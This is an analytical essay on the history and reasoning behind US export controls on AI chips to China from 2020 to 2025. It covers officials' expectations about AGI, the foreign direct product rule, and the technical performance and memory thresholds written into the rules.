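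Sullivan has kept asking around since leaving office. He read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass humans, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he had shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists found it totally credible and others less so. He admitted that he struggles with abstractions such as "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, and prefers to work on concrete risks such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. In early 2026, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he discussed an essay he wrote with Tal Feldman, another veteran of the administration, that sets out eight scenarios for the competition with China.

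Sullivan attached no number to "distinct possibility". Planning for AGI doesn't show that he thought it likely, since governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear accidents without expecting one in any particular year. He sounded more urgent in January 2025, three days before he left office, when he warned, in the summary by Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China won the race. He could believe that without being sure that AGI would arrive in those years, and he added that he was not "an AI doomer".

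His former staff have gone further. In March 2025 Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected AGI, or something close to it, within about four years. That September, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that "transformative capabilities" would probably come within three years. He gave this as the view of Anthropic, where he had become head of national security policy, and told listeners to discount it "in a healthy way". He argued that a country that thought the chance was even 60% or 70% should be preparing.

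Both men made these forecasts in 2025, when models were much better than in 2022, and neither was describing what he had expected in 2022. When the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked Chhabra how much a small probability of such "weird sci-fi stuff" had influenced past policy, Chhabra talked about what AI could already do for programmers and hackers. There is good evidence that by 2025 two architects of the chip controls expected powerful AI soon, but very little evidence of when they came to expect it.

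### The Situation Room exercise

The strongest sign that officials were thinking about AGI as early as 2022 is an exercise whose details remain classified. In Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), Sullivan said he began a planning process that year to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies met in the Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, then simulated how those moves would interact "to see how the race might unfold under different circumstances". Sullivan would not tell Time the results.

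In January 2026, The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* added a few details about the scenarios. They ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and all of them assumed that the United States would keep its export controls. By the time The Verge interviewed Sullivan, President Donald Trump had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell one of its best chips to China. Sullivan conceded that leaving out this possibility may have been "a failure of imagination on my part".

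Time puts AGI at the centre of the exercise, whereas The Verge mentions it as the extreme case in a broader study of rivalry with China. An exercise built around AGI would show much greater official interest in it than one that included AGI for completeness. Sullivan is the main source for both articles, so neither can settle which emphasis is right.

Neither article gives the month when the exercise began. If it began in December 2022, after ChatGPT came out, it is little evidence of the thinking behind the controls that the administration had announced in October. The assumption that the controls would continue is a weak clue to the date. It suggests that officials had at least settled on the policy, but Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, so the meetings could have begun at almost any time that year. The assumption also suggests that officials were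 exploring how the race would go with the controls in place, rather than whether to have them.

The war game is good evidence that Sullivan thought AGI was worth the time of senior people from half a dozen agencies, in a year when most of Washington was not thinking about it. But participants could accept the game's premise without believing it, and it is still unknown how many of them expected AGI, or how soon.

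### Memories and speeches

Almost all of this testimony comes from people recalling a decision they are proud of. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) faced the same problem when they interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy. They compared the interviews with reports from the time and other sources, partly to guard against "self-aggrandizements", and acknowledged that the method still had limits.

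Hindsight is probably the greater danger here. Larger models turned out to be much more capable, and an official who thought this fairly likely in 2021 may now honestly remember having been sure. Some officials also have more ordinary motives for shaping their accounts. Chhabra's employer argues for strict export controls, and some of its founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Sullivan and McGuire gave most of their interviews while the Trump administration was loosening the policy they had built. The witnesses were also close colleagues who have spoken to some of the same interviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

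Some of what these officials say is easier to trust because it doesn't make them look especially good. McGuire admitted that he had been unsure about scaling, and Sullivan did not claim to have foreseen what language models would do. Buchanan's stated belief in compute is also easier to trust, because it was in print before he took office.

On first reading, the speeches officials gave in 2021 and 2022 contain little of the theory. On 13 July 2021 Sullivan addressed a summit held by NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI. His *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) dealt with surveillance, disinformation, supply chains and the contest between democracy and autocracy, but did not mention scaling or AGI. He called semiconductors foundational to the economy, but also said that America's rivals saw "big data as a strategic asset" and that "we have to see it the same way".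 A year earlier, Buchanan had complained in *Foreign Affairs* that policymakers were too preoccupied with data.

Near the end of the speech, Sullivan mentioned "quieter initiatives" on export controls that would pick up pace in the coming months. The Wire China reports that as early as the presidential transition, his staff had received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Sullivan evidently knew more about the plans than he was ready to say in public, though his staff may not yet have persuaded him.

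Sullivan's next major speech on technology came on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the controls. He said that America could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The rest of his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) gives only modest support for reading this often-quoted line as a statement about the AI race. He listed computing (including AI, microelectronics and quantum systems), biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most "over the coming decade". He credited recent advances to computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets, which are the three parts of Buchanan's triad, and did not rank them.

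Chhabra later gave ChinaTalk a reason for the new goal that had little to do with AI. He said that during the Cold War the West had not aimed to stay just two generations ahead of the Soviet Union in technology. It adopted that more relaxed approach after the Soviet collapse, when America had no major rival planning to fight it. If China was now such a rival, the relaxed approach no longer made sense.

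The speech is still poor evidence that Sullivan was not thinking about AGI. He did not mention AGI in it, but he set up the Situation Room exercise that same year, and a national security adviser has good reasons to keep such things out of a public speech.

The best evidence from before ChatGPT comes from Chhabra. On 30 September 2022, a week before the controls and two months before ChatGPT's release, he spoke at an online Brookings event, *Global China* (2022). The Commerce Department had just told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and the moderator, Chris Meserole, asked whether more restrictions would follow. Chhabra said the government was worried about how some countries might use the chips for "modeling", large language models and weapons development. This supports his later claim that language models were a focus at the time, though it doesn't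 show that they mattered more than the other two uses.

Chhabra also told Brookings that the restrictions took account of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, as well as its computing power, because the concern was what happened when someone combined many of them. Training a large language model requires fast connections, but so does simulating nuclear explosions on a supercomputer, so this detail is consistent with either worry. He gave no forecast of when AI might become dangerous or decisive.

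In 2025 Chhabra told ChinaTalk that officials had talked so much about weapons because the use of chips in nuclear modelling and weapons design was "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time". He said chips were indeed used this way, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that everything in the official justification was "completely true" and that the controls did not need "AGI assumptions" to be smart policy. The two statements are compatible, but Chhabra's implies that officials chose their public arguments partly to suit their audience. Relying only on the speeches of 2022 would therefore lead a historian to underestimate how much the staff were thinking about language models. Using only the interviews of 2025 and 2026 would probably make the staff seem more certain of what was coming than they were.

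## Why did the theory lead to controls on chips?

A government that believes computing power drives AI progress could restrict chips or pay for more data centres at home. Biden's staff chose restrictions partly because chips looked easier to withhold from China than anything else that goes into AI, and partly because the Trump administration had recently found a legal way to block the sale of chips made in other countries.

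### What a government can keep from a rival

Sastry and colleagues published the fullest case for controlling compute in February 2024, sixteen months after the controls, so it cannot have persuaded the officials who designed them. But CSET's analysts had made a shorter version of the same argument in 2020.

Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Once researchers publish an algorithm, anyone can download the paper and share it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A company can keep a trained model secret, but a hacker who steals it can run it elsewhere. A chip, by contrast, can do only a fixed amount of work per second. If one company is using all of that capacity, nobody else can use it, and the owner can shut out an unwelcome user by unplugging a cable.

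Nobody can copy a skilled engineer, but engineers can move, and a democracy has limited power over where they live and what they work on. Talent is also hard to measure; citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. Chips are easier to measure because an inspector can count them and they have specifications, such as how many operations they perform per second and how fast they exchange data.

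Large AI projects are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the AI chip Nvidia was about to launch in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world were in the same size class as those used to train GPT-4. A government could still miss a data centre that was underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite photograph does not show what the computers are doing.

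Sastry and colleagues rated each input on four properties that make it easier to control:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards seeing compute as important because they study deep learning, an especially compute-intensive kind of AI. They also warn that limits on compute are likely to miss specialised military systems that need little of it. This is a weakness in the policy, because officials defended it mainly on military grounds.

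A government that could direct seven companies in four countries would control much of the world's supply of AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. In 2020, TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for making the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The other leading toolmakers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

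A week before the rules came out, Chhabra told Brookings that the administration wanted to restrict technologies that China would need a long time to reproduce. It also wanted to avoid controls that would shift American companies' sales to foreign competitors, he said. Chipmaking tools easily met the first condition. To meet the second, Washington needed either its allies' cooperation or a way to restrict their companies without it.

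### The foreign direct product rule

The Trump administration had already run into this problem. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told The Wire China that the listing achieved far less than officials had promised. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports.

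In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule was originally meant to keep American know-how out of weapons that foreign factories built for adversaries, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, a 2025 WIRED article based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts.

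Suppose Huawei designs a phone chip in China and hires TSMC to make it in Taiwan. No American company handles the chip, and it never enters the United States. But TSMC's factory uses American machines, so under the rule TSMC needs the US government's permission to deliver the chip to Huawei. If TSMC ignored the rule, it would risk losing access to those machines and to the American engineers who help maintain them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 CSIS analysis, notes that every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American technology.

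The rule drove Huawei's chip design business, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under President Obama, told WIRED that the rule covered items that were not sensitive and had nothing to do with AI. He said everybody expected this new use of the rule to end with Huawei.

McGuire was then leading research at the congressional commission on AI. He told The Wire China that he and his colleagues already knew the chip supply chain had a chokepoint, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

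The experience of narrower bans helps explain why Biden's staff planned to apply the rule to a whole country. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university got them anyway through shell companies and used them to build some of the world's leading supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to supply Chinese companies without also supplying the military. If sales to everyone in China were banned, American officials would not have to identify each front company.

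The plan for China also influenced policy towards Russia. Late in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, two people told The Wire China. Washington used the rule against Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022, making Russia the test case for a measure officials had been preparing for China.

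Alan Estevez ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. In October 2022 he said that the government should use the rule judiciously. Years later he told WIRED that "we started using it like candy".

### From the tools to the chips

The staff began with chipmaking equipment, as CSET had recommended, so that Chinese AI developers would have to keep buying their chips from American companies.

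WIRED reports that in 2021 some of Biden's national security staff stopped believing it was safe to keep China dependent on American chips, because Chinese developers could buy as many of the best ones as they wanted. Nobody knew what a language model trained on vast numbers of those chips might do.

The compute-centric theory seems to have made the most difference on this point. In 2020, before he joined the administration, Khan wanted to keep selling China good chips for civilian use, partly for the leverage this gave. That policy makes sense if chips are valuable mainly as goods that a seller can later withhold. But if AI improves with more compute, each shipment also adds to what the buyer can build, and a later ban does not remove the chips the buyer already has. Officials who believed more strongly in scaling therefore saw the sales as a worse bargain.

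Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Former officials told The Wire China that he wanted them to be narrow and told his team to "use a scalpel", although he said to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

Estevez took office that spring as head of the agency responsible for the rules. Soon afterwards, Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. If both articles have the sequence right, the president had already approved the plan by then. Others at Commerce may have known earlier, but the initiative clearly came from the White House.

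The staff also tried to predict how China would retaliate, such as by targeting an American company like Apple or cutting off critical minerals. In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan said the risk of retaliation was one reason for a "small yard, high fence", his phrase for strict limits on a few technologies and continued trade in the rest. He argued that a total cutoff would have provoked a far stronger reaction. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Sullivan described those restrictions to The Wire China in March 2026 as "quite manageable".

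### August 2022 to January 2023

By the summer of 2022, talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, and Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100. Officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the need to act seem more urgent and created an "enabling environment", but that the controls were not a response to them. That October, Estevez said the government had issued the rule because the rule was ready.

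The controls reached Nvidia first. On 26 August, the government told the company that it immediately needed a licence to export the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to Nvidia's statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100 Development*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) explains that BIS rarely sends such a notice, called an "is informed" letter, and that the regulation behind this one allows it when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in military use.

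Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors on 31 August and warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its shares fell 6.5% in after-hours trading, according to McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). Nvidia's rival AMD had to stop selling its top AI chip, the MI250, to China but could keep selling the older MI100. On 1 September, the government allowed Nvidia to continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100 and to fill orders through Hong Kong for another year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). The government evidently wanted to keep the H100 out of China without delaying its development.

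For the next month, outsiders could see only this part of the policy, and many thought it was a mistake. Nvidia had an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China. Critics argued that if it had to leave the market, its customers and their money would go to Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to compete with it. CSET's Carrick Flynn had given a similar warning in 2020. CSIS thought the criticism was reasonable but premature, because it applied only to a policy that banned chips and nothing else.

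In his 16 September speech, Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible". He described the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead as a "sliding scale". Under that older approach, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government refused exports that were for military use or that would cause the United States to lose its edge in commercial technology with military applications. It generally had less reason to object to other exports.

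Suppose each new generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. If a sliding limit keeps China two generations behind, it can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the limit stays fixed at the level of today's best chip, then after five generations China can buy only chips a thirty-second as fast as the best. Sullivan did not say in the speech which kind of limit he wanted. Six weeks later, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez was asked whether the limit on chips would rise as technology advanced, and he said he expected it to stay where it was.

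A fixed limit fits the compute-centric theory well, because the gap in computing power grows as chips steadily improve. Sullivan has since given this as the reason for the new goal. In his 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said that even before ChatGPT his team had a "conviction" that AI would transform basically everything and that compute was central to an advantage in it. He was less firm in mid-2025, when he said that language models affected his thinking after he had already accepted the case for controls. The earlier account is probably the better guide to his own thinking, since he claims less foresight in it. When he said "we" in the later interview, he may mostly have meant his staff.

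In the speech itself, Sullivan gave a different argument for export controls, one that didn't depend on any view about AI. He said that the measures against Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could not only prevent the spread of technology but also harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in the field.

The administration published the rules on 7 October. They limited sales of advanced AI chips based on speed and how fast the chips exchange data, and added restrictions that addressed criticisms of the August letter. A Chinese company could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. If it designed a comparable chip, the foreign direct product rule would stop TSMC, or any other foreign manufacturer that relied on American technology, from making it. Chinese factories would struggle to make it because they could no longer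 buy advanced American machines, and China would have trouble building replacements because the rules also covered American components for those machines.

Estevez called the package "business as usual" for his bureau. CSIS described it as "strangling with an intent to kill" and pointed out that it went beyond keeping China behind. The rules also cut off equipment to factories that were already making advanced chips, including a line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that had reached mass production only that year. CSIS seems closer to the truth on this point, because no previous administration had tried to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

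The United States first imposed the controls without its allies. According to Estevez, it had restricted about eleven kinds of tool that only American companies made, which gave it a little time before foreign competitors could offer replacements. He called the decision to go first a "down payment", meaning that American toolmakers would lose business before anyone asked Dutch or Japanese companies to do the same. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment.

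The administration could have tried to coerce Japan and the Netherlands instead of negotiating. It applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips in 2022 but did not extend it to chipmaking equipment made around the world until December 2024, and even then exempted both countries. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that negotiating "obviously" let China obtain more equipment than coercion would have. He still thinks coercing allies does serious long-term harm, but he said he could not prove it. By the administration's own reasoning, letting China obtain more equipment was a serious drawback, because the ban on selling it good chips was supposed to last because China could not make them itself.

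### How wide a ban?

Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more products, while the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting economic growth, wanted a more tailored list. He said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but always agreed on the direction.

The best-documented dispute came in 2023, when the administration was revising the rules. Nvidia had responded to the first version by designing the A800 and H800, slightly altered chips that it could legally sell in China. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments involved and the White House rejected the idea.

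Near the end of Biden's term, Raimondo told *The Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that export controls were only speed bumps. Her record is more mixed than those remarks suggest. In the 2023 debate she favoured other tighter measures, including wider geographic coverage. A person familiar with the talks with allies recalled that she was very willing to threaten them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that she also warned Nvidia in public that if it redesigned a chip to get under the limit and the chip still helped China with AI, she would control it "the very next day".

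She and Chhabra both thought that the controls would only buy time. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from eventually making its own chips. They seem to have disagreed about how much that time was worth, and therefore about how much American business the government should give up for it. An official who expects AI to transform warfare will give up more business for a few years' lead than one who sees AI chips as another important export.

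Companies also tried to change what the controls covered. The three big American toolmakers hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent letters to Congress and government agencies. A person familiar with their talks with the administration told The Wire China that the toolmakers had cooperated just enough to convince many officials that narrow rules would work. This let them keep doing a great deal of business in China, which the person thought "may actually have been a mistake". Nvidia was less successful. A former senior Commerce official said the company had opposed any limit, and might have done better by arguing about where to set it.

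Estevez told CNAS in October 2022 that nobody had ever asked him to weigh trade against security and that he did not consult his counterpart for trade. His account is hard to reconcile with his later description of a Commerce Department that wanted narrower limits. Sullivan was more candid. He told ChinaTalk that the level of the controls reflected the risk of retaliation, the need to bring allies and industry along, and disagreements within the government. He also conceded that his team had set some limits incorrectly.

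### Weapons, surveillance and AI

When the administration explained the policy in 2022, it spoke mostly about China's armed forces and police. A Commerce spokesperson said after the August letters that the government wanted to stop China from using American technology to modernise its military and abuse human rights. In October, Estevez told CNAS that the controls were "purely about national security". He said the restricted chips could improve sensors, precision-guided weapons and the ability to evade radar, and that China was already using AI to suppress its own people.

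The former officials who spoke to WIRED remembered a wider range of motives. Some said they had AGI explicitly in mind. Others worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking, propaganda or the design of biological weapons. Some feared that a powerful AI system would help its owner build an even better one, so that a small lead would grow into a decisive one. Others said their concern had little to do with AI, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company might have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles.

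The law partly determined the official reasons for the controls. The August letter to Nvidia relied on a regulation about military use, so BIS had to give a military reason whatever its staff thought about language models. A government can also more easily defend a ban on chips for missile design than one based on a forecast about software that few people had tried.

The official reasons account well for the special restrictions on Chinese supercomputer developers. They also explain why the ban covered commercial buyers, since military-only bans had failed and civilian purchases had supplied military laboratories. Officials also had a concrete example in the reported supercomputer for hypersonic missiles.

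Nuclear modelling and weapons design only partly explain a ban that would cost Nvidia a large and growing market. Chhabra has said that they used too few chips for export controls to make much difference. A laboratory that needs a modest number might get them through a front company, as the National University of Defense Technology did. It is much harder to smuggle enough chips for the largest AI projects year after year. The ban was therefore likely to hurt large AI developers more than weapons designers, which suggests that large-scale AI was an important target.

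Concern about surveillance is probably the weakest explanation for the controls. Estevez said China was already using AI for repression, and the rules let China keep the chips it had and continue buying slower ones.

The compute-centric theory does not explain every part of the October rules. They restricted equipment for making advanced flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops and does little to speed up AI training. The restriction was likely to hurt YMTC, a Chinese company that Apple had considered as a supplier for iPhones. Concern about China's chip industry as a whole explains this restriction much better than scaling does, and fear of war also partly explains it. The NZ Herald reported in October 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's military activity had made an attack on Taiwan seem more real to American officials.

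Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, rejects both explanations. He told The Wire China in 2025 that the military case for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real contest was over ordinary consumer and business uses of AI. He argues that China's army will get the AI it wants whatever Washington does about one Nvidia chip. If he is right about the army, the controls may not achieve their stated aim, but the officials who gave that aim may still have been sincere. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment had already asked Estevez in October 2022 whether the rules might hurt China's economy more than its armed forces. Estevez replied that national security would outweigh that consideration.

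Trump's first administration saw China as a rival and worried about its military, surveillance and chip industry. It acted against Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines. As WIRED observes, none of this required a belief in advanced AI. But Trump's officials did not stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies. Controls on chipmaking tools would probably have kept growing under any president elected in 2020, since both parties wanted them and the legal means already existed. The China-wide ban on AI chips looks much more like the work of a few people who believed that leadership in AI would depend on compute.

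The comparison is imperfect because Trump left office before language models had attracted much attention in Washington and before the invasion of Ukraine made sweeping technology bans seem normal. An administration without Chhabra and Buchanan might have reached the same ban a year or two later, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI.

Not everyone who approved the ban needed to share the theory. Estevez told WIRED that military planners would prefer a Chinese opponent with worse technology whether or not a turning point in AI was coming. But he also said the administration had won over the Dutch and the Japanese with the pitch that "Artificial intelligence is the future", and that "they bought that". The talks ended two months after ChatGPT came out, when the argument had become much easier to make. By October 2024 Sullivan was making it in public. In his *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan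 on AI and National Security* (2024) at the War College, he said that AI was advancing faster than other technologies had, and put its "sheer speed" first among the things that set it apart.

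## How did the rules turn computing power into legal limits?

The October 2022 rules restricted AI chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for how fast they calculated and the other for how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia found a way to avoid the second threshold in about a month. BIS has rewritten the limits several times since. The Biden administration also used compute to decide which AI developers had to report to the government and how many chips most of the world could buy.

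### Two tests for a chip

The opening of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives much the same military and human-rights reasons as officials gave in public. It describes AI as a tool for China's armed forces and police but does not mention scaling or language models. The rule's numerical limits are better evidence of what the drafters were thinking.

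The first test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. BIS later named the result total processing performance, or TPP. A score of 4,800 or more met the test. Bit length matters because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a limit on operations alone would depend on which kind the seller chose to advertise. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

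312 × 16 = 4,992

With 8-bit numbers, the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, and its score is again 4,992. The limit was 4% below that score. The A100 was then the most widely used chip for training large models.

This arithmetic bears on whether the controls were aimed at weapons or at AI. Simulating a nuclear explosion generally takes 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up. Neural networks tolerate rounding and train well on 16 bits or fewer. The A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, for a score of 1,248, far below the limit of 4,800. It reached that limit only on the short numbers that AI uses. The rules covered weapons laboratories separately, by banning supplies to any Chinese supercomputer that could do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second (or twice as many 32-bit ones) within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size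 of a large machine room.

The second test concerned the links between chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rules, gives the limit as a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more, in both directions, to or from chips "other than volatile memories". The A100's links ran at exactly that rate. Links matter in training because thousands of chips share the work. Each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and then the chips have to combine their results before any of them can continue.

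BIS restricted a chip only if it met both tests. This exempted products such as the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, which scores about 5,300 on the first test but has no fast links. Nvidia could also easily avoid the restrictions by slowing a chip's links, as it did with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing speed unchanged.

The slower links reduce training speed only slightly. Suppose each step of a training run takes 0.9 seconds of arithmetic and 0.1 seconds of exchanging results. With links at two-thirds of the original speed, the exchange takes 0.15 seconds and the whole step takes 1.05 seconds, so the run is 5% slower. Engineers can often avoid even this delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. Nvidia then slowed the links on the H100 too and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which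 was still legal even though it scored more than three times the limit on the first test.

### Performance density

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test for links between chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) and restricted any data-centre chip that either met the old limit of 4,800 or exceeded a new limit on "performance density". The new rules covered both the A800 and the H800.

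Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have cut a large chip into small ones, each under the TPP limit of 4,800, and sold customers more of them. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. If it were cut into three, each chip would have a TPP of 1,664 but the same density, because the area shrinks along with the performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) would restrict all three, because it covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Cutting the A100 into four would avoid this restriction, because each chip would have a TPP of only 1,248, but the customer would then have four times as many chips to connect.

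Below these limits was a second band, in which the seller had to notify BIS before exporting and wait for an answer. A data-centre chip fell into the band in either of two ways:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just underneath. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points short of the band. It has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 with most of the arithmetic disabled, which gives a density of 2.9. A designer can always lower density by using more silicon than the job needs, and the H20 did this to an extreme degree. Nvidia's specifications for the five chips compare as follows:

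| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Would have been legal | Legal |

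### Memory

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was larger and almost 20% faster. Neither set of tests covered memory, and the 2022 wording expressly excluded data transfers to and from it. Leaving memory out was a reasonable choice for officials worried about training, because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, though not in inference.

The H20, which Nvidia had cut down for China, can generate an answer for one user faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there. To produce each token, a chip has to read every parameter of the model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic takes it less than half a millisecond. The H20 can therefore give one user at most about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 48 for the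 H100, which has slower memory.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. By the same arithmetic, the H20's calculating units would be fully occupied at around 40 simultaneous users and the H100's at around 300. But every conversation also needs its own memory, and long ones need a lot, so the H20 stayed attractive for reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before they answer. The first reasoning model came out almost a year after BIS had settled on its new limits. The officials had chosen a measure that suited the AI of 2020, when nearly all the gains came from bigger training runs.

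In December 2024 the administration restricted memory itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (2024) calls HBM critical for AI and the whole package of controls "a bombshell". The limit is again a density, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* puts at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the kind in the H20, moves about 819 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 7. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced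 Computing* (2024), another law firm's summary, the limit was meant to catch HBM2, a much older generation, and the foreign direct product rule extended it to stacks made outside the United States. That extension was essential because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply.

These limits applied to memory sold on its own. They hurt Chinese companies that design AI chips and need foreign memory for them. They did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling Chinese buyers the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM3. This makes some sense if the goal is to keep China dependent on foreign chips, as Khan and Flynn wanted in 2020, but little sense if the goal is to limit how much computing China can do.

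The Trump administration was the first to treat the H20's memory as a reason to restrict it. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

### From chips to models

The White House applied the same idea to domestic policy on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about it, including how they protected the finished model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

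The threshold was about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3, and no known model had reached it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. With H100s running at 40% of their top speed, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In 2023 only a handful of companies could consider spending that much on one model.

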